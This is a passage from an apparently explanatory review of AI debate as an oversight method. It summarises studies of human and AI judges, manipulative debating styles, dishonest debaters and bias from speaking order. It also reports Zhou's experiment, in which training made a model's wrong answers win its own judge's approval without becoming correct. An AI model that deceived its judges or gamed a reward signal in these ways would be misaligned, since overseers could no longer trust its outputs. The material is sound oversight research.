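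The raw verdicts only partly fit the model. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose side A. This fell to 49.7% when side B used a manipulative style, and to 66.9% when side A did. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the smaller fall could easily be due to chance. Still, the evidence for the shift comes from comparing manipulation by A with manipulation by B, and the experiment doesn't show that manipulative styles help side A, the first speaker, more than plain argument does.

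The 95% interval for the overall shift, 2.9 to 14.2 points, reflects variation between judges but not between stories. There were only four stories, all light puzzles, so the effect could be quite different for a dispute about a scientific result or a piece of code.

#### Choosing manipulations that work

Liu and colleagues accepted an altered debate only if it swayed at least one AI judge and moved none the other way. They regenerated rejected debates until they passed. The 8.6 points are therefore probably more than a debater would gain by simply being told to use jargon or fallacies.

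Training would also select for what works, probably much more strongly. Liu and colleagues chose manipulations that worked on AI models and then tried them on people, whereas training reinforces whatever wins with the judge who gives the reward, over many debates. A trained debater could gain a larger advantage than 8.6 points. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers told the models which styles to use instead of letting them discover what wins.

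#### What a reply might change

The opposing speeches stayed the same, so nobody objected to a false dilemma, explained the jargon, or answered the extra reason in the verbose debates. The result is therefore closer to the effect of an unchallenged trick than of one that gets a good reply. In a real debate, an honest opponent could respond, and the effect might be much smaller.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a reply that made the manipulation obvious might make judges less likely to choose the manipulated side. Of the 297 people who judged altered debates, 88 correctly identified the manipulated side when asked after their verdict. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

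People were also bad at noticing manipulation. About 55% reported biased arguing in the altered debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side were no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%), which makes sense because that side was telling the truth about half the time. An honest debater should therefore explain why a particular inference is weak, because a general warning that the opponent is manipulative could make judges reject good evidence along with the bad style.

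#### When the honest side uses the same tricks

The manipulative styles helped both truthful and false accusations. The published counts imply that about 60% of judges were right when the truthful side used such a style, and about 43% when the other side did. In the plain debates, 51% were right. If both debaters used these styles equally well, the effects might roughly cancel out, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

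The dishonest debater benefits overall only if it uses tricks such as jargon and fallacies more often or more skilfully than the honest debater. It may well do so, because less of the good evidence supports its side. But a reward for winning also encourages the honest debater to use these tricks, which could make debates harder to follow even if neither side gains.

Judges did no better than guessing in plain debates, at 51%. If the same change in odds applied to a debate that 90% of judges would otherwise get right, a manipulative opponent would reduce that share only to about 86%. How much these tricks matter in practice therefore depends on how well the honest debater's evidence persuades judges when the opponent doesn't use them.

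#### Speaking first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%. A consistent preference for the first speaker would be a predictable error unrelated to the arguments.

However, Liu and colleagues had the truthful side always speak first in two stories and second in the other two, so the apparent effect of speaking order may come from the stories or the particular debates written about them. The estimate for manipulative styles avoids this problem because every story had altered versions of both sides. Developers could largely cancel a real order effect by running each debate in both orders and averaging the results. A judge's weakness for certain arguments is harder to cancel because developers would first have to know about it.

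#### Where judges went wrong

The judges' written explanations give a better idea of how a judge comes to accept a weak argument. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The culprit is Fiona, whose pointed heels left marks in the bedroom carpet. The other suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. Among the judges who explained their verdict on this story, 85% of those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. Many of those who were wrong thought the pockets gave the colonel an opportunity to hide the necklace.

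This looks like a mistake about partial transfer. The colonel did have large pockets, but so would many innocent guests, so the pockets are weak evidence that he took anything. Liu and colleagues asked judges for verdicts, not for how acceptable they found each premise, so we can't be sure that the judges overestimated this step.

Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from manipulation, though. Across all four stories, judges who relied on it sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time. Judges who cited inconsistencies sided with that debater in only two of eight cases, but eight cases are too few to draw a conclusion from.

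Irving and Askell hoped that good judges could be picked out, but what people said about themselves gave little support for this. Experience of judging or taking part in debates didn't reliably make people more accurate, and familiarity with the manipulation didn't help them resist it. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't. More confident judges were no more accurate and were slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater, so giving more weight to confident verdicts, one of the ideas on AISI's list, probably wouldn't have helped.

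## Do human judges end nearer the truth after a debate?

If lies usually lose when challenged, people should be right more often after a debate than before it. But a debate could fail to help them, or even make them less accurate, if debaters can win by exploiting judges' predictable errors. Judges of the detective-story debates did no better than guessing, even when neither side used a manipulative style, but several other studies with human judges have had more encouraging results.

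### Debates about stories the judge has not read

In the first two experiments, from 2022, Parrish and colleagues asked people hard reading-comprehension questions and showed them debates of one or two turns. Neither length made people more accurate. The judges could skim the story themselves within a time limit, so the debaters knew only a little more than they did, and the short debates gave the honest debater little chance to answer a misleading argument.

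Michael and colleagues held longer debates and didn't let judges see the story. In 91% of the debates, the judge started between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. Most of the debaters had debated competitively, and twelve belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges decided when to end the debate and lost a few points for each extra round.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a gap that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that someone who had read the story would get about 92.5% right. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, but dishonest debaters won only 16% of their debates, so an honest opponent seems to prevent more than half of these deceptions. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right about equally often after debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 offered little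 evidence as a debater, and about a third of what it quoted repeated its earlier quotations.

Debate between AIs helped human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 possible arguments and a second copy picked the one it rated most persuasive. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debate and 78% after consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. The researchers chose the judges from a group of 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, so less careful judges might do worse.

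### Why these judges were wrong

Both teams reviewed the wrong verdicts and recorded their causes. Some verdicts had more than one cause. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts with each main cause, with a dash where a team reported no figure.

| Cause | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
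|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52 | 74 | – | – |
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 20 | 13 | 46 | 67 |
| Judge missed or misread something | 20 | 11 | 38 | 25 |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 24 | 3 | 29 | 5 |
| Honest side didn't answer the opponent | 0 | – | 21 | 26 |

Judges usually trusted a wrong consultant because they never saw the passage that would have exposed the lie. Many asked for contrary evidence, but a judge who receives none can't tell whether a dishonest consultant is hiding it or an honest one has none to show. Gullibility was less common. Khan and colleagues found that in 14% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had gone along with the consultant without any plausible evidence.

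In debates, the honest debater was more often at fault. The story often contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the honest debater chose a weaker one or repeated one already used. Judges also stopped too soon. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the honest debater had no chance to answer the argument that had just persuaded the judge. Requiring one more round would allow a reply.

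Both teams take these errors as a sign that stronger debaters would make judges more accurate, because the honest side would stop missing good evidence. Khan and colleagues have some evidence for this, since human judges were less accurate when the debaters were weaker models, although the questions were different too. But the error analysis probably makes the honest side's mistakes look more important than they are. A researcher who knows the right answer can usually find something the honest debater should have said. It is much harder to think of a lie that a better dishonest debater would have told, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

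Neither study measured transfer. Khan and colleagues attributed only 2% of wrong debate verdicts to an invalid leap of logic by the judge, but this doesn't show that judges rarely overestimate how far premises support a conclusion. A judge who never sees the decisive quotation will probably give too much weight to the others, and the researchers would have recorded this as the honest debater's failure to use the evidence.

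### Judges who already have an opinion

To test judges who already had opinions, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies about factual claims, giving an answer and a confidence rating before and after each one. GPT-4o argued the cases using reference sources, and judges could ask questions.

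"Mainstream" and "sceptical" describe a judge's general views, not whether the judge was right about a particular claim. For example, a judge who believes masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The two groups were about equally accurate at the start.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
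| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges finished 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). The 4.7-point lead could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups' leads.

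Rahman and colleagues later also tested human judges on claims about climate change. They reported that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics, so its lead was apparently smaller for climate.

In the published figures, judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when a consultant argued alone for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued alone for the right one. In debates, where judges heard both sides, these rates fell to 15% and 45%.

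An honest opponent therefore greatly reduced the harm a misleading argument could do, which supports the view that lies lose when challenged. But many judges who started with the wrong answer would probably have changed their minds if they had heard only the honest side. A dishonest debater can still do a lot of harm just by giving people who are already wrong a reason to keep their answer.

### Judges who know little about the topic

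Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing. Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims. In the supersonic example, the claims were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose again.

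Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 judges who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who took part in a consultancy. Judges whose general belief was false gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though more than half were still wrong afterwards. Among judges whose general belief was true, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

The next table compares how often judges switched in each direction in this study and in the COVID-19 study. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

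| Study and protocol | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

Debate did better than consultancy because judges who started out right were much less likely to abandon the right answer when an honest debater was there to defend it. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong.

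Some of the 16-point rise in the study by Carro and colleagues may be luck. The judges in the debate group started below 50% accuracy, so they would have improved a little just by guessing again. But guessing wouldn't explain why judges who were initially wrong switched three times as often as those who were right. Two further groups also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, with 58 judges switching from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. A gain of about 10 points is therefore a better estimate than 16.

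#### Does the correction carry over to related questions?

To check whether judges learn about the topic or only memorise the answer to one question, Carro and colleagues had 89 other people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, after a debate about American policy in the 1970s, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

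These judges got 58.4% of the new questions right, compared with 50.6% of the original claims before the debate. Carro and colleagues think this shows that the benefit carries over, because judges who answered the question they had seen debated scored about the same, at 57.6%. But the evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the new questions runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have been guessing, and the new questions may have been easier than the original ones.

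The debates also made it unusually easy for judges to apply what they learned to other questions. Carro and colleagues told the debaters to argue in line with the general statement behind their claim. In the supersonic example, the debaters therefore openly disagreed about whether a working aircraft existed, which a judge also needs to know to answer the question about the accident. A debate confined to the details of American policy might have taught judges less about the topic.

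### What confidence reveals

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after consultancy and from 58% to 68% after debate. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, about twice the increase after a debate.

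Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between a judge's probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than if they had always answered 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

In some experiments, the most confident verdicts are still more accurate than the rest. Khan and colleagues found that 94% of debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right, about 6 points more than for all verdicts. About two thirds of verdicts met that cut-off. The same cut-off helped more in the study by Carro and colleagues, raising accuracy from 61% to 74%. Even verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time, so these judges were overconfident. Confident judges of the detective stories were no more accurate than others,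 so developers would need to test whether confidence predicts accuracy for their own judges and questions before relying on it.

Judges who are more confident in a wrong answer before a debate tend to be less likely to correct it. In the COVID-19 study, among judges who started with the wrong answer, those less than 40% confident switched to the right one in 62% of debates, and those more than 70% confident did so in 33%. This is what the odds calculation predicts. Carro and colleagues also found slightly larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference could be due to chance.

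### Comparison with simply trusting the AI

*Confirmation bias* studies open consultancy, in which a person asks a question and the AI system gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct. This is closer to how people normally consult AI than a setup in which the system argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In its main experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They gave their own view, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to check.

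*Confirmation bias* reports that the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. People overall were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting all of them.

This experiment shows why an opponent might help, although it included no debate. People who believe an AI system is usually right may not look hard for evidence that it is wrong, and may not recognise such evidence when they find it. An opponent with the relevant knowledge could show them that evidence.

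A smaller pilot that did include debates had less success. All 192 participants could discuss the questions with GPT-3.5, and half also read a one-turn debate in which it argued for both answers. Those who read the debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for GPT-3.5 alone. Neither side could reply to the other in a single turn, so the pilot provides little evidence about full debates.

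*Confirmation bias* also notes that its researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model. Debate's 10-point lead over ordinary consultancy doesn't show whether it would also beat open consultancy from such a model. But people who simply defer to an AI system are accurate only while it is trying to give correct answers.

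### How debate can help on average and still mislead many judges

Average accuracy rises whenever a debate corrects more judges than it misleads. Let a be the share of judges who start out right, h the share of those judges who switch to the wrong answer, and c the share of the others who switch to the right one. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·c − a·h

In the COVID-19 debates, 63% of the judges' verdicts were right beforehand. Debate corrected 45% of the wrong verdicts and made 15% of the right ones wrong. As shares of all verdicts, these were about 16.5% and 9.6%, for a net gain of 6.9 points. Roughly three people moved away from the right answer for every five who moved to it.

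The same formula shows that debate could make well-informed judges less accurate. If 90% of judges had started out right and switched at the same rates, accuracy would have fallen by about 9 points. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 75%. Judges who know more would probably be harder to mislead, so 75% isn't a reliable threshold. But a gain among judges who start near 50% or 60% doesn't show that debate is safe for questions that people already answer well.

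Misleading arguments don't explain all of these switches, since some judges may have been guessing and some honest debaters argued badly. Counting switches also leaves out the 91 judges in the COVID-19 debates who started wrong and stayed wrong, though the dishonest debater may have given some of them a reason to keep their answer. Altogether, the wrong answer won 30% of the debates. In training, all of those verdicts would reward the dishonest debater, including the ones where the judge never switched.

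### Why assigned sides are not the worst case

The AI debaters in these experiments were ordinary models instructed to defend a given answer. Developers train such models to be honest, which makes them poor liars. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer, and reduced the problem by choosing wrong answers that were fairly plausible. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to stick to a general position, partly because both might otherwise drift towards the truth and end up saying the same thing in different words.

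A model may also argue less well for a claim it doesn't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested this by letting models choose a side and then rerunning the debates with the sides changed. Models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. An AI system that believes the false claim it defends, or has been trained to defend false claims readily, could therefore be harder to beat than the dishonest debaters in these studies.

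Human debaters avoid some of these problems, but Michael and colleagues warn that the debaters in their study may have given up too easily or failed to discover the most effective dishonest strategies. These debaters had only a few months to practise against a small group of judges, far less practice than a training run would allow.

The dishonest debaters also could not choose what to lie about. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore describe judges' average performance, not their performance against the most misleading claims a debater could find. A judge who is right on 84% of the questions researchers assign could still be wrong on nearly all the questions a dishonest debater would choose.

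## Are AI judges harder or easier to mislead than people?

Training a model through debate takes more verdicts than people could reasonably give, so developers will probably rely on AI judges for most of them. An AI judge often knows more about the subject than a layperson, which should make it harder to mislead. But it may still be unable to tell which of two arguments is sound, and some AI judges do worse after reading a debate than when they answer the question without one.

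In 2024, the Google DeepMind paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended tests of AI judges beyond reading comprehension. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four are far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

For three of the datasets, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. On these, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate after a debate than when it answered alone, but all of them did better still when they read the article themselves. The researchers point out that in the similar experiment by Khan and colleagues, verified quotations alone seemed to help judges more than quotations and arguments together. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the evidence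 rather than the arguing.

On five other datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. The researchers thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from debaters no more capable than itself. They also suspected that models trained mostly to answer questions directly weren't used to judging arguments. But showing the judges six worked examples didn't help, and asking them to reason before deciding sometimes made them less accurate.

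To find out why the strongest judge failed, the researchers read 24 debates that it had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles built from simple statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opposing argument, but the judge ruled for the opponent. The puzzles call for valid deduction, so the judge seems to have had trouble even with full transfer. The researchers studied verdicts and transcripts but did not measure how far the judge accepted each premise.

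The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer, which could easily mislead a person too.

Even these judges were harder to mislead when there was an opponent. When a lone consultant argued for the answer it thought was right, judges found the argument equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. Adding a second debater to oppose the answer made judges much better at rejecting it when it was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right.

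### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave AI judges the same questions about little-known technologies that they gave human judges, again with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
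| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 became more accurate and Gemma-3-4B became less accurate, and only these two changes were statistically significant. Two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also became less accurate, but not significantly.

All the larger models ended up far more accurate than the people, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. They also started with fewer mistakes to correct, so comparing improvements in percentage points makes them look worse than they were. GPT-5.2's error rate fell by 37%, compared with 28% for the people. However, the evidence for GPT-5.2 is limited because its roughly 200 verdicts cover only 100 claims. It judged each debate twice, with the arguments in a different order.

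Gemma-3-4B is the clearest example of debate misleading a judge. It did better than chance before the debate but no better than chance afterward.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. The small models may have been unable to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5's arguments, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to it in ability. Similar ability would explain why debate didn't help Claude Sonnet 4, but not why its accuracy fell by six points, although that fall could be due to chance. Consultancy lowered its accuracy by about eight points, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so an honest opponent gave it little measurable protection. People did clearly better when there was an honest opponent.

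### Judges told what to believe

Many of the human judges began with a false belief about the technology. To imitate them, Carro and colleagues told AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The next table shows how often these judges chose the right specific claim before and after. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with true beliefs are calculated from the published averages.

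| Judge and protocol | False belief: before | False belief: after | True belief: before | True belief: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 20% | 44% | 62% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 13% | 8% | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 11% | 21% | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 17% | 6% | 86% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 4% | 20% | 97% | 100% |

Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. The changes were small, with ten fewer correct verdicts out of 198 when the starting belief was false and four more when it was true. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4, moving its accuracy closer to 50% in both cases. This is probably because a debate always includes someone who defends the judge's starting belief, while a consultant argues against it half the time.

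The pattern isn't universal. Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate with either belief, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash.

Telling an AI judge to hold a false belief is an imperfect substitute for a real false belief. People who believe that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft don't know that Concorde flew, but the AI judge may well know this and be pretending it doesn't. After a debate, it may change its answer because it stopped pretending rather than because it learned anything, or keep the wrong answer only because it was instructed to.

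The instructions also conflicted, telling the judge to respond authentically from the assigned point of view but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between models may reflect how they handled this conflict. They report that Rahman and colleagues used similar instructions, yet found that AI judges with assigned personas were more accurate than people and than AI judges without personas.

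To give the small models an intended belief, Carro and colleagues combined instructions with demographic details and direct changes to the models' internal activity. The most effective combination produced that belief only 79% of the time. Debate lowered these models' accuracy by an average of 8 to 11 points, whichever method the researchers used.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests judges on problems whose answers they can, at least in principle, check themselves, unlike facts about technology, which are hard to check without looking them up. It uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. Another copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether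 the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no model has to defend an answer it rejects.

The judge is scored on macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but scores 41 out of 100.

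The researchers also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of relying on the debaters' arguments. The last two columns of the table give these rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
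| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two differences are not. The researchers conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the three successful pairs, the critic might give an input on which the program fails, or an example that doesn't fit the proposed rule, which the judge could then test. Judges in these pairs approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often.

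In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was little or no better than the judge. These judges also checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarise its view as if it were testimony. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. Checking may also just be a sign of a more capable judge. With only five pairs, the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis.

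A stronger judge benefits less from having a critic. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B raised the score in consultancy from 69 to about 81, while the score in debate stayed near 84. The gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.

The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example, seem to have led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions. Simpler instructions improved its score in consultancy and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which is probably the better estimate for that pair.

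#### Why rebuttals made no difference

Removing everything after the critic's opening statement had no measurable effect on the scores. In the successful pairs, the short and full versions of the debate led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Cutting debates from three rounds to one also had no significant effect in the 2024 experiments.

A judge may still need replies. The critic's opening statement was itself a reply to the proposer's solution, and it accounted for the whole gain, while the argument that followed added nothing. Neither debater was assigned a side, so the proposer defended its own solution and the critic gave its own opinion of it. A debater trying to mislead the judge might save a new argument for a later round, and the honest debater would then need another turn to answer it.

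For the same reason, the experiment shows how well judges use a critic that is fallible but not trying to deceive them. Judges in the successful pairs scored within 3 points of the critic, so they seldom corrected its mistakes. The gpt-oss judge lost little accuracy by trusting its critic, because the critic was about as accurate as the judge. A critic that lied would probably have reduced the judge's accuracy more.

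#### When the answer key is wrong

Judges can also look misled when they aren't. The researchers had previously tried debate on another set of programming problems, BigCodeBench, where judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. They traced the difference to faulty problems and tests. One problem was to list the dates from a start date to an end date, including both. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the correct answer according to the test was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, so a sensible verdict counted as a mistake. A review flagged 646 of the 1,140 problems for faults of this kind or for unclear wording.

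### What persuades a judge apart from the truth

An argument can win for reasons unrelated to whether its conclusion is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied such reasons in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* by using questions with no agreed answer, so their experiment can measure which arguments win but not how accurate the judge is. Most of the questions were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models debated 145 of these questions in pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

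When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. Some of this may be bias in the judge, but the second speaker can also answer all three of its opponent's statements, while the first speaker can answer only two. Having both debaters write at the same time removes this advantage.

The 2024 experiments, by contrast, found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and writing at the same time. The two findings are compatible. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. If the order is random, the judge is right 70% of the time overall, and that average doesn't show the bias towards the second speaker. Human judges of the detective stories seemed to favour the first speaker, although that may have been due to the particular stories.

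All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view, which Carro and colleagues had identified beforehand by asking each question several times. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's view, it rated the ones that didn't as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer and more elaborate stories. They take the debate results as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

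A simpler explanation for those results is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared the debaters' views on many of the questions and so already favoured the side they believed in. When the debaters wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in an average of 84.5% of debates, regardless of which model defended it. Two models that debated a question and then swapped sides usually tied, with a clear winner in only 185 of 870 matches. Carro and colleagues also think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role in its decisions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an AI debater's sincerity persuades judges.

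The mismatch between verdicts and quality ratings still suggests that a judge's opinion of an argument may not reliably predict the judge's verdict. But different models gave the verdicts and the ratings, so the mismatch may partly reflect differences in how the models assess arguments.

### Answers that only look right

A judge can also approve a wrong answer when nobody has argued for it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics with itself as the judge. The judge saw each question and a proposed answer, but not the correct answer, and training reinforced whatever it approved. Zhou limited how much the model could reason before answering, which kept most of its answers wrong.

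Training the model raised the share of its answers that the judge approved from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The judge approved 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. Other models that took no part in the training also approved more of the wrong answers. Qwen3-14B, for example, approved 57% of them before training and 77% afterwards, so the trained model had not just learned to exploit a quirk of its own judge.

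Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown a proposed answer scores its plausibility rather than its correctness. The judge could solve 93% of the math problems without seeing the proposed answers. But when Zhou showed it an answer and told it to recompute the result and reject anything doubtful, it still approved 72% of the wrong answers. It approved only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, even though it could still see the proposed one.

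This experiment had no opponent, so it doesn't show what would happen in a debate, where a critic could point out the error. The gap between approval and accuracy also can't be larger than the share of answers the model gets wrong. It was about 9 points when the model could reason at length, compared with 74 points in the main test. The result does show that a judge may fail to use knowledge it has, and a test of that knowledge would not reveal this failure.

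### What the judge must be able to check

Writing down an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou found that the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave slightly worse verdicts on computer programs when it committed to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. In debate, the judge usually can't solve the whole problem either, but a good rebuttal reduces it to a smaller problem that the judge can solve.

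Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. The honest debater objects that the program fails on a list containing only −5 and −2. The judge needs to follow the program through those two numbers and see that it returns 0, which isn't in the list, but doesn't need to know how to write the program.

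A judge that can't do this knows only that someone objected. In the proposer–critic debates, an objection is some evidence because the critic was free to agree. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, an objection multiplies the odds that the solution is wrong by 4. When the sides are assigned, the opponent objects whether or not the solution is wrong, so the objection alone should leave those odds unchanged. Taking the critic's word may therefore work reasonably well in proposer–critic debates, but it is useless when the sides are assigned.

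The more persuasive a misleading argument is, the more reliably the judge must check the rebuttal. Suppose the argument leaves the judge 75% confident in a false claim, and the honest debater replies with a counterexample. If the judge can tell real counterexamples from fake ones 90% of the time, one that passes its check has a likelihood ratio of 9, and confidence in the false claim falls to 25%. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and confidence falls only to 67%, so the judge still favors the false claim after a correct rebuttal. In this example, the check has to be right more than 75% of the time for the honest debater to win.

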